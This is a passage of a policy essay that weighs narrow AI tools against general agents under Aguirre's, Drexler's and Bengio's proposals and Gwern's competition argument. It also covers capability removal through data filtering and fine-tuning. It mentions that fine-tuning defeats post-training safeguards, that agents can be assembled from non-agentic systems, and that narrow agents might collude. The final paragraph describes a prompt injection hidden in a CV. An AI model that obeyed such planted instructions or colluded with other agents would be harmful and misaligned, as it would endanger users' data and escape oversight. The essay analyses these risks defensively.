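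A safety case is a documented argument that a system's risks are acceptably low. Suppose approving a safety case takes as long as a review in the earlier BSI example. Merging ten tools would then save 18 days, or €78,408, so merging would be unprofitable only if the extra audits in tier 2 cost more than that. If regulators required no safety case for tier 1, the firm would have no per-system cost to save, and merging would only add work. Aguirre's tiers therefore discourage merging only if the requirements for narrow tools are light enough.

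His liability rules depend on autonomy as well as scope. Developers and operators of a system with all three properties would have to pay for any harm it caused, even if they had been careful. Liability would also be "joint and several", so a victim could recover the full amount from our firm even if the model's developer was mostly to blame. A system that is weak, narrow or passive could qualify for a safe harbour, under which the ordinary rules would apply and the firm would usually pay only if it was at fault.

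Suppose each of the ten uses has a 1 per cent chance a year of causing €1 million of harm, and our firm is at fault in a fifth of the cases. Its expected liability is €20,000 a year under the ordinary rules and €100,000 under Aguirre's strict ones. Merging the tools into an assistant that only advises keeps the firm under the ordinary rules, because the assistant is still passive. Letting the assistant act without approval triggers the strict rules and raises expected liability by €80,000 a year.

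The safe harbours could bring back a per-system cost. To claim one for a narrow or passive system, a developer needs an approved safety case. A cautious firm might want a safety case for each of its ten narrow tools, but it would need only one for a passive assistant. A simpler safe harbour covers models trained with little computation and requires only a credible estimate of the amount. But Aguirre counts the computation used to train the original model as well as any fine-tuning, so an exam scorer adapted from a very large model probably wouldn't qualify.

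A per-system cost is no obstacle to the approach that Bengio and colleagues propose, because its safety argument doesn't depend on having many tools. Our firm could replace its ten tools with one system that estimates the probability that an essay deserves a B or that a borrower will default, and would then pay S once, plus U for each use.

### Whether agents outcompete tools

All three proposals assume that people will accept limits on what AI systems do. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern argues that competition will work against those limits for two reasons.

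There is an economic reason to remove a person who must approve every result, because that person eventually becomes the slowest part of the process. If an automated exam scorer takes one minute per essay and a teacher takes four minutes to check the mark, making the scorer instant would reduce the total only from five minutes to four, while removing the teacher would reduce it to one. Gwern notes that in chess contests that paired people with programs, the programs had improved so much by around 2007 that teams increasingly lost through the human partner's mistakes.

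The other reason is that agents can be more intelligent than tools. An agent that can choose which data to study, how long to compute and when to look something up can learn more efficiently than a tool that only answers questions. An agent can also choose not to act, so with enough experience to learn when acting helps, it should do at least as well as a tool.

This argument is strong against proposals that rely on AI systems lacking autonomy, but weaker against Drexler's. His services can include agents, and he would not object to one that fixes a software bug and then stops. He argues that general agents with open-ended goals add little value, because a collection of services that can develop new services already offers the same functions and is easier to control. He also expects that competition will give people little reason to hand over strategic decisions, as opposed to the work of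 carrying them out.

The success of coding agents supports Gwern on autonomy, but it doesn't settle the dispute with Drexler, because these agents mostly do tasks that have an end. A better test would be whether companies that let AI choose their goals and long-term plans outperform those that delegate only individual tasks. The think tank RAND, which has modelled the economics of a "Tool World" and an "Agent World", also separates the two by autonomy rather than scope. Its tools assist people, while its agents can copy themselves and work without people.

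Gwern accepts that regulation may slow the adoption of agents, but a per-system cost doesn't, because the exam scorer's technical file costs about the same whether or not a teacher approves the marks. Aguirre's liability rules do make autonomy more expensive, though perhaps not by enough. If checking an essay takes four minutes at €32 an hour, the labour cost in the 2021 EU study, the extra €80,000 of liability equals the cost of checking 37,500 essays. A thousand schools would reach that number with fewer than 38 essays each. For strict liability to keep teachers involved, the expected harm would have to be much larger than in this example.

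Automation bias can also give a tool more autonomy without any change to its software. If teachers accept an exam-scoring tool's marks without checking them, the tool is in effect deciding the grades.

### Dangerous tools and agents made from tools

A narrow tool can be dangerous because of what it does well. For example, a model trained only on genetic sequences might suggest changes to viruses. It couldn't send an email or make a plan, and a scientist would have to test every suggestion in a laboratory. But if it were good enough, it could help someone make a virus more contagious. Restricting the model to one task wouldn't protect the public, and neither would requiring human approval, because the person giving the approval might be the attacker.

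Aguirre's tiers could underestimate this danger. The model is strong only in intelligence, like AlphaFold, so it would fall into tier 1 and face no requirements during training. Regulators could still demand a safety case before release. Aguirre acknowledges the general problem in the chapter *Engineering the future* of *Keep the Future Human*, where he compares a tool to a chainsaw, which is not inherently unsafe but can hurt people. He also wants strict limits on publishing powerful systems that anyone can modify, because users can remove built-in safeguards.

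Rules that apply to one tool at a time can also fail to cover an agent built from several of them. Bengio and colleagues warn that someone could repeatedly ask their non-agentic system what an agent would do to reach a goal, and use other software to carry out the answers. They propose using a second copy of the system as a guardrail to block questions or answers that are too likely to cause harm. They also note that narrow agents might collude.

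Drexler and Aguirre are more optimistic about combining parts. Aguirre favours systems made of several components that people can monitor and understand, even if some components are opaque. Drexler argues that a collection of services need not behave like a single agent, but adds that the conditions for avoiding this need more study.

Our firm could link its CV sorter and its ranker to an email program, so that they read applications, choose candidates and send rejections with nobody involved. These linked tools would have more autonomy than a merged assistant that only answers a recruiter's questions. But if regulators count the linked tools as one system, the firm pays S once either way, so it has no reason to choose the assistant based on the per-system cost.

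### Removing abilities from a model

Developers can also limit a model's capabilities by leaving material out of its training data. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They used a classifier to find medical content in the training text, down to individual words and parts of words. In one version they hid this content from the model, and in another they left it in the text but did not train the model to predict it.

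The largest model trained with the medical content hidden predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a 7,000th of the computation. Removing whole documents instead of words was much less effective, equivalent to cutting computation by a factor of about 30. Models trained on filtered data scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and did not do noticeably worse in biology, other sciences or the remaining subjects. The effect increased with model size, but the largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models, so the result may not hold for them.

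In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters, after filtering the training data to remove biology documents that could help someone develop a weapon. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training and did not visibly damage unrelated abilities. The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models whose dangerous knowledge the team had tried to suppress after training.

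However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone gave them, and they answered many more questions correctly when each came with a scientific abstract that contained the answer. An agent that can search the web might therefore recover some of what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search tool directly, so the model may add little. The protection is probably weaker where the information is easy to find but hard to apply.

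Fine-tuning a model for one task is much less likely to remove its other abilities. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 paper by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain and are easy to revive. One of the 2025 experiments is consistent with this. The team used a method called circuit breaking to disrupt a trained model's handling of dangerous biology, then fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological weapons. The protection quickly stopped working, whereas the filtered models still lacked this knowledge after the same fine-tuning.

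If our firm fine-tunes a general-purpose model on marked essays, the fine-tuned model can therefore probably still sort CVs. The fine-tuning might even weaken safeguards that the supplier added after training.

Training a narrow model from scratch is sometimes impractical. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained small networks on a puzzle: deciding whether the number of ones among 16 chosen digits was odd or even. None of 40 networks learned it within two billion examples when trained on it alone. When the training also included four easier versions with four digits each, 27 of 40 learned it. Some narrow skills may therefore need broad training. Michaud and colleagues call the puzzle contrived and note that a self-driving car doesn't need to learn from a huge library of text. But an essay scorer probably needs broad training, since pupils can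 write about almost anything.

The same team tried to make trained networks narrower by deleting the parts that one task did not need. The skills were often entangled, so a deleted skill could come back after a little more training. The skills separated better with extra training that pushed unneeded connections towards zero. A developer can therefore sometimes narrow a model's abilities, but it takes more work than ordinary fine-tuning. Our firm would have to pay for that work ten times to give each tool its own narrow model. A shared model's training data needs filtering only once, and this protects all ten tools whether or not the firm merges them.

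A broad model can be safer than a narrow one in a particular field. For example, a general assistant whose developer filtered out dangerous virology may be less useful to an attacker than a specialised tool for designing viruses.

### When ten tools share one model

Michaud and colleagues report that developers usually make specialised models by fine-tuning general ones rather than training new ones. Many narrow products consist only of instructions and an interface around a supplier's model. The table shows which reasons for preferring narrow tools still apply to such products, and whether merging the products would change that.

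| Reason to consider a tool safe | Does it apply to a thin layer over a general model? | Does merging remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators know which task to test | Yes | No, if the assistant has a fixed list of tasks |
| It has no means to act outside its task | Yes, if the surrounding software withholds them | Yes, if the assistant gets every tool's permissions |
| It lacks dangerous knowledge | Only if that knowledge is missing from the shared model | No |
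| It cannot pursue broad goals | Only as far as the layer restricts it | It can, if the assistant handles longer and more varied tasks |
| It fails separately from other tools | Partly, because they share the model's faults | Yes, for faults in the layers around the model |

Of the arguments for narrow AI, Drexler's is weakened least by merging, because it never depended on a tool knowing little. A general-purpose model can do a bounded job if the software around it restricts what it receives, how long it works and what it can change. These restrictions have to hold when users try to get around them. An exam scorer with an open chat box and web access can be used for many other tasks, even if it is advertised only for scoring exams.

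Using one model also weakens a safeguard that separate services could provide. Drexler suggests that services can compete with and check one another. If the exam scorer and the program that reviews its marks run on the same model, the reviewer may miss the scorer's mistakes because it makes the same ones. Our firm could use a different model for the reviewer even if it merged its other tools.

Aguirre's argument about combined properties still holds if regulators judge the product together with its permissions. If they judge the underlying model instead, they could put all ten tools in the same tier as the assistant. His definition of autonomy includes systems that someone could easily modify to act alone, and many tools that are thin layers over current models would meet it. The firm would then gain no regulatory advantage from keeping its tools narrow, and Aguirre's tiers would no longer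 discourage merging them.

The argument that a tool is safe because it can do only one thing mostly doesn't apply to thin layers. It still applies to small models trained for a single purpose, such as some image classifiers, and to models that lack particular knowledge because developers filtered their training data. A per-model compliance cost would harm safety most if it led developers to replace these models with a general one.

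For a firm that already runs ten tools on one general-purpose model, the main danger in merging them is that the assistant gains access to everything. Suppose an applicant hides an instruction to the AI in a CV. With separate tools, the instruction can affect only the software that handles applications, but in an assistant with all ten tools' permissions, it might also reach pupils' marks or borrowers' files. The firm can avoid much of this danger by giving the assistant only the data and permissions each task needs, and by starting each task without memory of the others. It would still save on technical files, but the assistant would be less convenient for customers who want one task to draw on another.
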